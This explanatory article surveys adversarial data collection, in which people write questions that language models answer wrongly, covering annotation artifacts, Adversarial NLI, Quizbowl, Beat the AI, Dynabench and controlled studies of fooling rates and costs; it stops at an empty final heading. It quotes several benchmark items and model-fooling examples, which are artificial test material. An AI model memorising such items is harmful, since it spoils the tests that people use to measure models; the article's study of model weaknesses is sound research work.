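# Writing questions to stump language models, and how hard it has become

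## What it means to write questions against a model

In adversarial data collection, people try to write questions that a given language model, an AI system that responds to text with text, will answer wrongly but other people can answer. The questions are used to test and train models. Researchers have collected questions this way since about 2018 and still do. In November 2026, Google DeepMind opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 2026).

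One question of this type asks which of the four compass directions appears in no US state's name. Sung, Gor and colleagues, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, collected it from expert trivia writers and tested it on people and models. The three human answers they print are all "East", which is correct. The three model answers are "South", "West" and "East". A person who knows a few state names can rule out the other three directions by thinking of North Dakota, South Carolina and West Virginia. The researchers classify the question as "multi-step reasoning". A likely reason for the wrong answers is that a great deal of text mentions West Virginia, but very little mentions that no state has "East" in its name. A model that relies on which words occur together will therefore tend to produce a direction that does appear in a state's name.

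People have a modest advantage on this item. Its human-model margin, the probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the same probability for skilled models, is 0.142, or about 14 percentage points, and the models behind that estimate date from 2024 or earlier. Sung and colleagues contrast this item with one they judged ambiguous, which asks which country has the world's largest desalination plant. Both models and people missed it. Even if models reliably get such a question wrong, it doesn't belong in the collection, because missing a question with no clear answer doesn't show a weakness in the model.

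### Accidental clues in ordinary test sets

The practice began as a response to test scores that looked too good. The clearest case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers showed paid online workers a sentence (the premise) and asked them to write three more (the hypotheses): one that must be true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that cannot be true (contradiction). One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailment says that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral hypothesis says that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction says that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

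All three are correct. The problem is visible only across the whole dataset, because workers in a hurry reused the same few tricks. They made contradictions by adding "no", "never" or "nobody", neutral sentences by adding a purpose, and entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their worked example turned running dogs into "animals outdoors".

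Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called such habits annotation artifacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* and measured how well they predict the correct label. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and word pairs occur in them. Without the premises, the classifier could not do the task as intended, but it still labeled 67% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%, compared with 35%.

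They then split the test items into an easy part, which this classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong, and tested three strong inference models on each. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues took this as evidence that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The drop supports them and undermines the overall score, but 72.7% is still more than double what guessing would give, so the model must have been making some use of the premise.

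Other datasets had the same problem as SNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a model that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same type of artifacts in hypotheses written by language models instead of hurried workers.

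Gururangan and colleagues explain why deleting the easy items afterwards can fail. If someone removes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, and a classifier can use that pattern instead. The easy items also contain real inferences that a model ought to learn, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggested, among other things, a system that flags formulaic sentences while people are still writing.

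### The loop, step by step

Adversarial data collection puts a model in that position. The procedure that Nie, Williams and colleagues describe in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) shows each step.

1. The writer drafts. A paid worker gets a short passage and a target label, say "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis to fit.
2. The model answers. This is the model in the loop, the one that responds to each draft while the writer works. The writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
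3. The writer revises. If the model chose the right label, the writer tries again on the same passage, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds. If the model chose wrongly, the writer stops and explains what probably went wrong.
4. Other people check the answer. Two of them judge the item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree.
5. The researchers keep or drop the item. An item goes into the test set only if it fooled the model and the checkers upheld the writer's label. Drafts that the model got right can still serve as training data.

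One passage in the collection describes a Mexican newspaper editor and ends with his assassination. The writer's hypothesis, labelled as an entailment, was that another individual "laid waste to" him. The model labelled it neutral, both checkers agreed with the writer, and the writer guessed that the model had not recognised the idiom. Another passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer hypothesised that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, intending this as a contradiction, but the model labelled it an entailment. One checker agreed with the writer, another chose neutral, and a third checker's vote kept the item in the collection.

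Revision works better when the writer can see what gave the answer away. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2018) describes a trivia project in which writers saw the system's five best guesses and, in colour, the words that matched its training data. In a question about the opera *Madama Butterfly*, the aria title "Un Bel Di" appeared in red because it alone was enough for the system to name the opera. A writer who sees that can describe the aria instead of naming it. Many writers reworded familiar clues in this way until the matching phrase was gone.

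### Raw and verified fooling rates

The loop also yields a measurement of the model. The raw fooling rate is the share of attempts in which the model's answer differs from the writer's. The verified fooling rate is the share of attempts in which the model was wrong and independent people confirmed the writer's answer. Say that writers make 1,000 attempts, the model disagrees with the writer in 150 of them, and the checkers uphold the writer in 90 of those 150. Then

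$$\text{raw rate} = \frac{150}{1000} = 15\%, \qquad \text{verified rate} = \frac{90}{1000} = 9\%.$$

In the other 60 cases, the writer had the wrong answer or the question had no single right one. A gap of this size is realistic. Across Nie and colleagues' whole collection, the raw rate was 18.5% and the verified rate was 9.5%, so only about half of the apparent successes were confirmed.

The gap between the raw and verified rates matters more as models improve. Suppose the writers in the example keep making mistakes at the same rate, producing 60 faulty items, while the model's genuine errors fall from 90 to 10. The raw rate is then 7% and the verified rate 1%. Six out of seven apparent successes are the writer's error, and anyone who looked only at the raw rate would think the model seven times easier to fool than it is.

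Trivia questions go wrong in more ways than inference items. Sung and colleagues asked editors and players to flag questions that rest on a false statement, depend on opinion (Columbus's "most famous" ship) or leave something unspecified (the colour of a flamingo's feathers, which depends on its age). Editing and complaints from the players cut the 399 submitted questions to 182. Without such checks, even a striking result is hard to interpret. *BrainBench* (2026) is a set of 100 questions that its makers consider trivially easy for people, yet all eight models tested got the same three questions wrong in every run. These may be real blind spots, but the benchmark has no formal human baseline, so people might also get them wrong.

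Even a verified rate depends on the writers as well as the model. More skilled writers, easier passages or a more helpful interface would raise it even if the model stayed the same. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a shared platform for such collections, therefore warns against comparing rates across tasks with different interfaces and models. The rate also covers only the answers that someone checked. When the model and the writer agree, the answer usually counts as correct without a check, though both may be wrong.

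### Neighbouring practices

Three other methods share some of the vocabulary. Adversarial filtering takes existing items and discards those that a chosen model answers correctly, so no writer reacts to the model. *HypoNLI* (2020) accordingly lists it and repeated rounds of human writing as separate remedies for artifacts. Automatic text perturbation uses a program to alter existing items, such as by changing single characters or adding a distracting sentence to a passage, so it is limited to changes simple enough to leave the right answer the same. Attempts to elicit harmful output aim for replies that a model should refuse to give, such as dangerous instructions, whereas adversarial data collection aims for wrong answers to harmless questions.

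### Three senses of "hard to stump"

A claim that some model has become hard to stump can refer to three different measurements.

- **Old items no longer fool it.** Researchers take a set that defeated earlier models and score the new one on it.
- **New fooling items cost more attempts.** Here the unit is tries, or minutes, per success. Nie and colleagues' writers made 5.7 tries per passage on average and spent a little under five minutes for each verified error.
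- **The fooling items that people do find need rare expertise or many retries.** For Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the limits of expert knowledge, more than 1,000 specialists contributed to a set of 2,500 questions, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Retries matter because a model may answer the same question correctly on one occasion and wrongly on the next.

A model may do well on an old question set because its developer trained it on that set, or on questions much like it, while a patient writer can still find new failures as easily as before. How hard they are to find also depends on who is looking. Kiela and colleagues noted in 2021 that paid online workers were finding it harder to fool models, but they expected linguists to succeed far more often. A rise in the number of attempts per success may therefore mean only that one group of writers has run out of ideas.

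In recent figures, the largest gap in scores comes from how repeated attempts are counted. Pass@k measures what a model can do by counting a success if any of k attempts is right, while pass^k measures what it does every time by requiring all k to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that accompanies the Google DeepMind contest, tested 18 models on simple questions in families of four related prompts. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt. On pass@4, scored by family, they reached 100%, which leaves no failures for a question writer to find. On pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, so about one family in seven had at least one wrong answer. Question writers usually record only one answer to each draft, so they will miss many of these errors or mistake an occasional error for a consistent weakness.

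## How the early collections were run, 2018 to 2022

The models that people tried to fool between 2018 and 2022 were small by later standards, and each did a single job. One might label a pair of sentences, another might highlight the answer to a question in a passage, and neither could hold a conversation. Many were versions of BERT (Google, 2018) or RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019), networks already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which researchers then trained further on examples of the task. The fooling rates from these years apply only to that generation of models.

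### Trivia writers who could see what gave the answer away

The project that Wallace and Boyd-Graber describe drew its writers from Quizbowl, a contest for school and university teams. A moderator reads out a paragraph-long question, and a player from either team may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The clues run from obscure to obvious, so the player who knows the most can answer first. People who write for these contests already know how to make a question hard but fair. 115 of them contributed 1,213 questions, and there were prizes for the questions that the organisers used in live matches against a computer.

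They wrote against two systems. One was a search engine that matched the words of the question against stored text. The other, which the researchers added in a second round, was a neural network that read the words in order and chose one of about 25,000 possible answers. For the search engine, the interface highlighted the words behind the match. For the network, it highlighted the words on which the guess most depended, meaning those whose removal would most reduce the probability of that guess. The researchers used a quick approximation instead of deleting each word in turn:

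$$\text{importance of word } i \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the network gives to its guess, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$ inside the network. The derivative measures how sensitive $f$ is to small changes in that list. Multiplying the derivative by the list estimates the effect of setting all the numbers to zero, which is roughly like removing the word.

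Wallace and Boyd-Graber illustrate the process with a question about Johannes Brahms. The first draft said that Karl Ferdinand Pohl had shown the composer the pieces on which he based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system answered "Brahms" almost at once, and the writer saw that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system changed its answer to Chopin. A later sentence included the title of the *Variations*, and the system answered "Brahms" again, so the writer gave the title in German.

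Writers could submit a question even if it did not fool the system. The project therefore has no fooling rate, and its main result is the difference in accuracy between ordinary Quizbowl questions and the new ones. One system tested was a simpler network that no writer had worked against. Given the full text of each question, it answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 32.4% of those written against the search engine.

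The new questions were no harder for people. Experienced players attempted 60 of them, mixed with 60 from a national high-school championship. They got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and they buzzed earlier on the new ones. In a live match on questions from the first round, a national-level team beat the best trivia system at the time 300 points to 30. On ordinary questions, the same system had beaten a comparable team 475 to 200.

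To learn what made the questions difficult, the researchers classified a random sample of 100, some under several headings. Rewording was the most common trick, at 38%. The network recognized suicide from the phrase "the taking of one's own life" but answered "Arthur Miller" to a question about a "self-inflicted method of death". A quarter of the questions needed several steps of reasoning. One asked for the man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech, and the model answered Martin Luther King instead of Abraham Lincoln. Fifteen percent required combining known facts, 7% contained a clue that suggested the wrong kind of answer, and 5% needed logic or arithmetic. The last category, at 26%, was questions about facts the systems had never seen, which a system that had read more might well have answered.

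Questions written against the search engine also lowered the accuracy of the neural networks, but questions written against the network hardly affected the search engine. Unfamiliar material easily disrupted the network. It could recognise a question about Tiananmen Square from the words "World Economic Herald", but not after the writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. Clues of this kind had little effect on the search engine.

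### Three rounds of paid workers

Adversarial NLI collected far more items, using workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Nie and colleagues paid a standard rate plus a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the checks, and they raised the pay as the rounds became harder. The collection was dynamic, meaning they replaced the model between rounds, whereas a static collection uses the same model throughout.

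In round 1, the workers faced BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In round 2, they faced RoBERTa, trained on the same data plus a fact-checking dataset and the items collected in round 1. The researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers would gain little from exploiting a quirk of a single copy. For round 3, the researchers added the round 2 items to the training data and used passages from news, fiction, transcripts of trials and debates, and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

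| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, all passages | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Raw fooling rate | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Verified fooling rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per verified error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

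Most of the fall in the verified rate came between rounds 1 and 2, when the researchers switched to a better network and also gave it more data, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed. The type of network stayed the same between rounds 2 and 3, and the Wikipedia passages allow a fairer comparison. On those passages, the verified rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9% after training on about 45,000 more items. This comparison still assumes that the writers were no better at fooling models in round 3 than in round 2.

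Each confirmed error took an average of about 5.5 attempts in round 1, 12 in round 2, and 14 or 15 on the Wikipedia passages of round 3 (one divided by the verified rate). The mean number of tries in the table also rose, but this may be partly because the limit on tries per passage went from five to ten after round 1. The median, which the limit affects less, also doubled.

Time is a less clear measure. The time per verified error rose only from round 1 to round 2 in Nie and colleagues' figures, although they write that it went up with later rounds. The mean time on Wikipedia passages then fell slightly, even though the workers needed more tries. They had probably become faster at writing each hypothesis.

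The kinds of item changed as well. An expert tagged 500 items from each round, and the share that depended on numbers or quantities, often dates and ages, fell from 38% in round 1 to 32% in round 2 and to 10% or 17% in round 3 (the paper gives both figures). One round 2 item, written in 2019, states that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The passage describes a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name, so the statement is true of the two films together, but the model called it a contradiction. Items that relied on wordplay, implication or the meanings of words became more common in round 3. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger model pushed writers towards more creative items. The new passages could also explain the change, because Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, while stories and transcripts don't.

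Some of the difficulty was specific to the model in the loop. BERT scored zero on the round 1 test items because only items that fooled it were included. RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, got 47.6% of them right, compared with 33% for guessing. In rounds 2 and 3, the models in the loop were differing copies of RoBERTa, and they scored about 20% on the items written against them. That is below chance, so the writers had mostly found errors that the copies shared.

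### The same reading task against three models

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect of the model more cleanly by running three collections with the same task, interface and pay, each against a different model. The weakest was BiDAF, a 2017 design that had not first been trained on large amounts of general text. The other two were BERT and RoBERTa. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

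The writer read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The model then highlighted its own answer, and a program compared the two by their shared words. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the writer's answer, and $R$ is the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's answer, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the writer highlights "New York" and the model highlights "New York City", then $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.8. A score above 0.4 counted as a win for the model, and the writer had to try again.

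Workers earned $2 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model. The average task took a little over nine minutes against BiDAF, twelve against BERT and eleven and a half against RoBERTa, so pay averaged about $13 an hour against BiDAF, the weakest model, and about $10 against the other two. The researchers reviewed samples of each worker's output by hand and discarded all work from anyone who fell below an 80% standard. They also had three other people answer each test question and kept it if at least one of them agreed with the writer.

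| | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fooling rate | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that another person could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Score of one randomly chosen person | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Score of BiDAF | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Score of BERT | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| Score of RoBERTa | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

Scores are average $F_1$ on a scale of 0 to 100. The model scores come from fresh copies trained only on SQuAD. On ordinary SQuAD questions, BiDAF scored 70 and the other two models scored about 87.

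If the share of answerable questions was the same throughout each collection, the verified rates were about 52%, 40% and 36%. These rates are much higher than those in Adversarial NLI, but they are hard to compare. A model that has to pick out the right words from a passage can go wrong in more ways than one that picks among three labels, and the check was easy to pass because only one person in three had to agree.

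Difficulty carried over much better from stronger models to weaker ones than from weaker to stronger. Questions that BiDAF had answered wrongly were only moderately hard for RoBERTa, while those that RoBERTa had answered wrongly were very hard for all three models. People also found the RoBERTa questions somewhat harder, so part of the extra difficulty was not specific to models. Even so, RoBERTa trailed human performance by 47 points on the questions written against RoBERTa, compared with 14 points on those written against BiDAF.

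Some of that lead was luck. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models had answered none of the questions written against them exactly right, but the retrained models got between 12% and 19% exactly right. The questions they now got right had exploited quirks of a single training run, so the researchers recommend writing questions against several models at once.

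The question writers adapted to each model. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of a sample of 100 ordinary SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF. As the models became stronger, questions shared fewer consecutive words with the passage and more often required outside knowledge or several steps of inference. Comparison questions did not follow this trend. They made up 11% of the set written against BiDAF but only 1% and 3% of the sets written against BERT and RoBERTa, probably because BiDAF was especially bad at them. A set collected this way therefore contains many questions of the types its own model answered badly.

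### Points instead of piecework

Two projects published in 2021 turned question writing into a game. In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers write yes/no questions and statements about everyday things, such as that a playing card can cut soft cheese. The workers played against RoBERTa and marked each of its answers right or wrong.

Fooling the model earned 5 points, plus 4 for using a suggested topic and another 4 for using a suggested phrase, such as "larger than". A failed attempt earned 3. Players spent part of their time checking one another's questions. A player lost 3 points if the checks led to their question's removal, and 2 if the final answer differed from their own. Every 300 points was worth $4.40, so the best win paid about 19 cents and a failure about 4.

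The game's designers could change the fooling rate without changing the model. The raw rate at which players beat the model rose from 26.8% in the ten days before the designers began showing players a chart of their own performance to 35% in the ten days after. When the designers sent daily notices about questions that had failed the checks, checkers agreed with the players more often, but the questions became easier for models because players avoided anything a checker might dispute.

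Talmor and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa five times during the game, which stopped players from repeating the same trick. As they retrained it, the accuracy of a much larger outside model on the new questions fell from 74% to 66%. They kept 14,343 of the 144,682 questions players wrote, at an average cost of 17 cents each. People answered 94.1% of these correctly, and the best model of the time answered 70.2%. GPT-3, which was not trained on the task, got 52.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

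The other game, *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), had no model in the loop. Google employees wrote true or false claims about a Wikipedia page and tried to fool other players, who saw two claims and had to find the false one before time ran out. Players could give up points to see evidence. If they chose correctly, the writers received whatever points were left over, and if they chose wrongly, nobody scored. Writers therefore did best with claims that took effort to judge but that a careful reader would get right. A simple search program showed writers which sentences it would retrieve as evidence for a claim, which encouraged them to avoid the page's own wording.

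Players chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. BERT, given the relevant evidence, misjudged 21.9% of the claims. These rates are not properly comparable, because the players were racing a clock and BERT did not have to find the evidence. Still, claims written to fool people seem to be hard for people as well as models, and nothing in the game's design favours claims that only a model would miss. The game did reduce accidental clues. A classifier that saw only the claim got 61.9% right, compared with 79.1% on an earlier fact-checking dataset. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that had fooled both players and models. About half relied on the order of events or on some other inference, and 22% relied on paraphrase. One writer, for example, wrote that Charles Evans Hughes shuffled off "this mortal coil" in Massachusetts, instead of that he died there.

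### A benchmark that was not supposed to end

All of these projects stopped once they had enough questions. Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues presented in 2021, was an attempt to keep collecting them. Its makers included several people who had worked on Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI*. Anyone could open it in a web browser, try to fool a current model and see which words had influenced the model's answer.

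The argument for continually collecting new questions starts from saturation, which occurs when scores on a test are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates strong models. GLUE, a well-known collection of language tests, saturated within a year, although its makers had thought in 2018 that existing methods could not solve it. A fixed test cannot get harder as models improve. On a platform where people keep writing questions against the best current model, a better model faces new questions, and the rate at which people still fool it measures progress.

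Dynabench opened with four tasks. Two of them, natural language inference and reading questions, continued the two earlier collections. For sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, some workers edited real review sentences and others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts instead of using online workers, because the judgements were difficult. In the later rounds, the analysts also made small changes to about half of the texts to make hateful ones harmless or the reverse.

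Kiela and colleagues report verified fooling rates between 33% and 44% for the four tasks and conclude that language processing was far from solved. The 33.2% rate for inference needs caution because Adversarial NLI, which supplied nearly all of the items, reported 9.5%. The Dynabench total is only about 1,000 items larger, too few to explain the difference even if every new item had fooled the model. The two papers must have counted differently, but Kiela and colleagues don't explain how.

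They answer several objections. One is that writers may concentrate on the latest model's weakness, so that each new model fixes it but forgets something an earlier one had learned. They propose testing every model on all previous rounds as well as the newest. Another objection is that scores are hard to compare when the test keeps changing. They reply that machine translation researchers already accept this, since their yearly competitions use new test sets. They concede that a collection cannot anticipate models that don't exist yet, and hope that having writers test their questions against several different models comes close enough. Free-form answers were another limitation, because the platform needed a quick way to decide whether the model was wrong.

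Cost is the objection with the clearest numbers. A checked example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models improved, since more attempts would fail, but they bet that the data would stay useful for longer. The collections of the time don't show whether it did. Their prices also varied with the method. Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or $0.75 each, and Talmor and colleagues spent far less.

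### What the writers thought of it

In 2022, the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection ran a competition on Dynabench. In one track, participants were asked to write 100 reading questions to fool the best question-answering model of the time, which was not updated during the competition. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their entry in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, so they were similar to the expert writers whom Kiela and colleagues expected to do much better than paid workers.

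By their own judgement, before any independent check, the experts had fooled the model 55 times in 100. The platform had correctly scored 45 of these as successes and wrongly scored the other 10 as failures. It had also wrongly scored 2 failures as successes. Bartolo and colleagues' workers had managed 44% against an earlier, weaker model. The experts had also skipped passages that looked hopeless, without recording how many, which inflates their rate.

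Working alone, they needed an average of 25 minutes and 37 seconds for each success. For groups, they multiplied the length of each session by the number of people in it, which gave about 46 minutes of labour per success for pairs and 74 for all three together. That is about 23 and 25 minutes on the clock, so extra people barely sped up the work, though the estimates are rough because pairs had only 19 successes and the full group had 5. Romero Diaz and colleagues found that their predictions of which questions would succeed agreed only weakly or moderately, and they suspect that this led to long discussions.

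The platform missed the 10 successes mainly because of the word-overlap score. For a question about what a film producer had been working on, the writers' answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model left out "A sequel to" and so named the wrong film. Four of the seven words match, so $P$ is 1, $R$ is 4/7 and the score is 0.73, well above the threshold. In another case, the model gave a walkway's closing time as 3:30 pm instead of 6:00 pm and still scored about 0.53, because most of the words in its answer matched the writers' answer. *Beat the AI* uses the same rule to calculate its fooling rates, which probably miss some errors too.

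As the writers learned what worked, the share of successful questions in their solo sessions rose from none in the first to 61% in the last. The model was good at names and dates, even when a passage contained several similar ones. It did badly on questions that asked for both "what" and "why", or that needed information from separate parts of the passage. It also tended to give short answers, so the writers asked for the "full location" of a television plot. The correct answer was a mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean, but the model gave only the ocean. The writers say that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably not helpful for real-life use, and they suggest that future platforms also score how natural a question sounds.

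## Controlled experiments on what adversarial data is good for

The early collections had no comparison group of writers who worked on the same passages for the same base pay but without a model to fool. This left it unclear whether a model learns more from adversarial questions than from ordinary ones, and whether a test made of adversarial questions ranks models fairly. Several 2021 papers examined these problems.

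### A randomized trial of question writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, recruited 984 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 741 wrote questions. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA (a similar network with slightly higher accuracy), and the third wrote with no model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage and highlighted the answers. Writers earned $0.75 for five questions, and those who faced a model got another $0.15 for each question it answered wrongly, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

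Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. The researchers then built three training sets from the passages on which someone had fooled BERT. The first contained the questions that fooled it, the second a random sample of everything the BERT group had written about those passages, and the third a sample from the writers with no model. Each set had about 11,300 questions, and all three had the same number of questions about any given passage. The random sample from the BERT group makes it possible to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The researchers built three larger sets in the same way for ELECTRA.

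They then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. They tested the models on the questions from *Beat the AI*, which other workers had written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and on 12 outside datasets, including trivia, news, biomedical and school textbook questions. The table shows the percentage of questions RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each of the three BERT sets. The last column is a simple average of the 12 outside scores.

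| RoBERTa's training questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 | 38.0 |
| Random sample from writers trying to fool BERT | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 42.6 |
| Questions written with no model | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's scores on other adversarial questions by six to eleven points and lowered them on most outside datasets. The one large exception was DROP, a set of questions that require counting and arithmetic. It fits this pattern because its questions were also collected against a model. RoBERTa got 38.1% right on DROP after training on the random adversarial sample and 24.4% after training on questions written with no model. On the other outside datasets, it averaged 43.0% after the adversarial training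 and 45.7% after the non-adversarial training.

The pattern was less regular for the other networks. BERT gained only two or three points on the questions written against RoBERTa and BERT, and nothing on those written against BiDAF. It also lost more than RoBERTa on the outside datasets, doing significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on questions written with no model. Training ELECTRA on questions written against it, rather than on ordinary ones, did not improve its results on the *Beat the AI* questions.

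Models trained on the random sample did better on the outside datasets than models trained on the questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Faulty answers could also explain the result. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and when a writer gives a wrong answer, it can look as if the model was fooled. The fooling questions therefore probably contain more errors than the random sample, and a model trained on them learns some of those errors.

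People also asked about different things when a model was present. Of the 1,130 validation questions written with no model, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". In validation sets of the same size, the counts were 103 and 182 for the random sample from the BERT group, and 50 and 159 for the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so writers who noticed this moved on to other subjects. A model trained on their questions gets less practice with dates and names, which ordinary questions often ask for.

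Mixing the new questions with 23,100 ordinary ones from an existing dataset removed much of the random sample's disadvantage. RoBERTa averaged about 47% on the outside datasets with the random sample added, 48% with questions from writers who had no model, and 42% with the fooling questions. It reached 47% when trained on the existing dataset alone, so adding the fooling questions lowered its score. BERT, which started much lower, improved with the fooling questions, but improved more with either of the other two sets.

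### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if writers kept going while the model kept learning. Running a large collection for years was impractical, so they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever experiments and the trial of Socrates. Workers wrote hypotheses about the paragraphs, and a model decided whether each hypothesis followed from its paragraph.

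One group of workers wrote without a model. A second tried to fool a static copy of RoBERTa. A third tried to fool a dynamic model, which started as the same copy, but the researchers retrained it after every round on all the hypotheses the group had written so far, including those that had not fooled it. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses over 20 rounds of 550, and each round took about a day. At least three other people labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a hypothesis if the first three agreed or if, after a disagreement, four out of five did.

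The verified fooling rate against the static model stayed roughly constant over the 20 rounds, though it fluctuated because different workers took part and some were better at fooling models. Against the dynamic model, the rate fell as retraining continued. Wallace and colleagues show both trends in a graph but do not give the rates in the text. They stopped at round 20 because accuracy on the validation items was levelling off.

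For the main test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the ten paragraphs without trying to fool a model or seeing its responses. They covered as many kinds of reasoning as they could. Fifteen workers labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers removed 21 for which nine or fewer workers chose the intended label. People got 93.2% of the remaining labels right.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary hypotheses did best on this test. After that it improved little, while the models trained on adversarial hypotheses kept gaining. After round 20, the best model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary hypotheses, which implies that model scored about 79%. The model trained on static data scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. A dynamic hypothesis cost about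 twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues consider it better value because additional ordinary hypotheses added so little in the later rounds.

The hypotheses suggest why. In round 20, a worker with no model wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the paragraph states almost directly. A worker facing the dynamic model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, which has to be inferred from the paragraph's statement that his father was one of ten children. The model got it wrong. The table compares the three collections and also gives ALBERT's accuracy on the researchers' test. ALBERT is a different network that no writer had worked against.

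| | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed the checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Distinct word pairs, in samples of equal size | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Labels a model could guess from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| ALBERT's accuracy after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The drop in guessable labels overstates the improvement, because the dynamic collection was also more evenly balanced between labels. Always choosing the more common label would be right for 58.5% of the hypotheses written with no model and 54.6% of the dynamic ones. Guessing labels beat this baseline by about 17 points on the first set and 15 on the second, a much smaller drop. ALBERT's results matter more, because they show that the benefit of dynamic data was not specific to RoBERTa. But ALBERT gained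 only 2.7 points over training on ordinary data, about half as much as RoBERTa.

### Why the results differ

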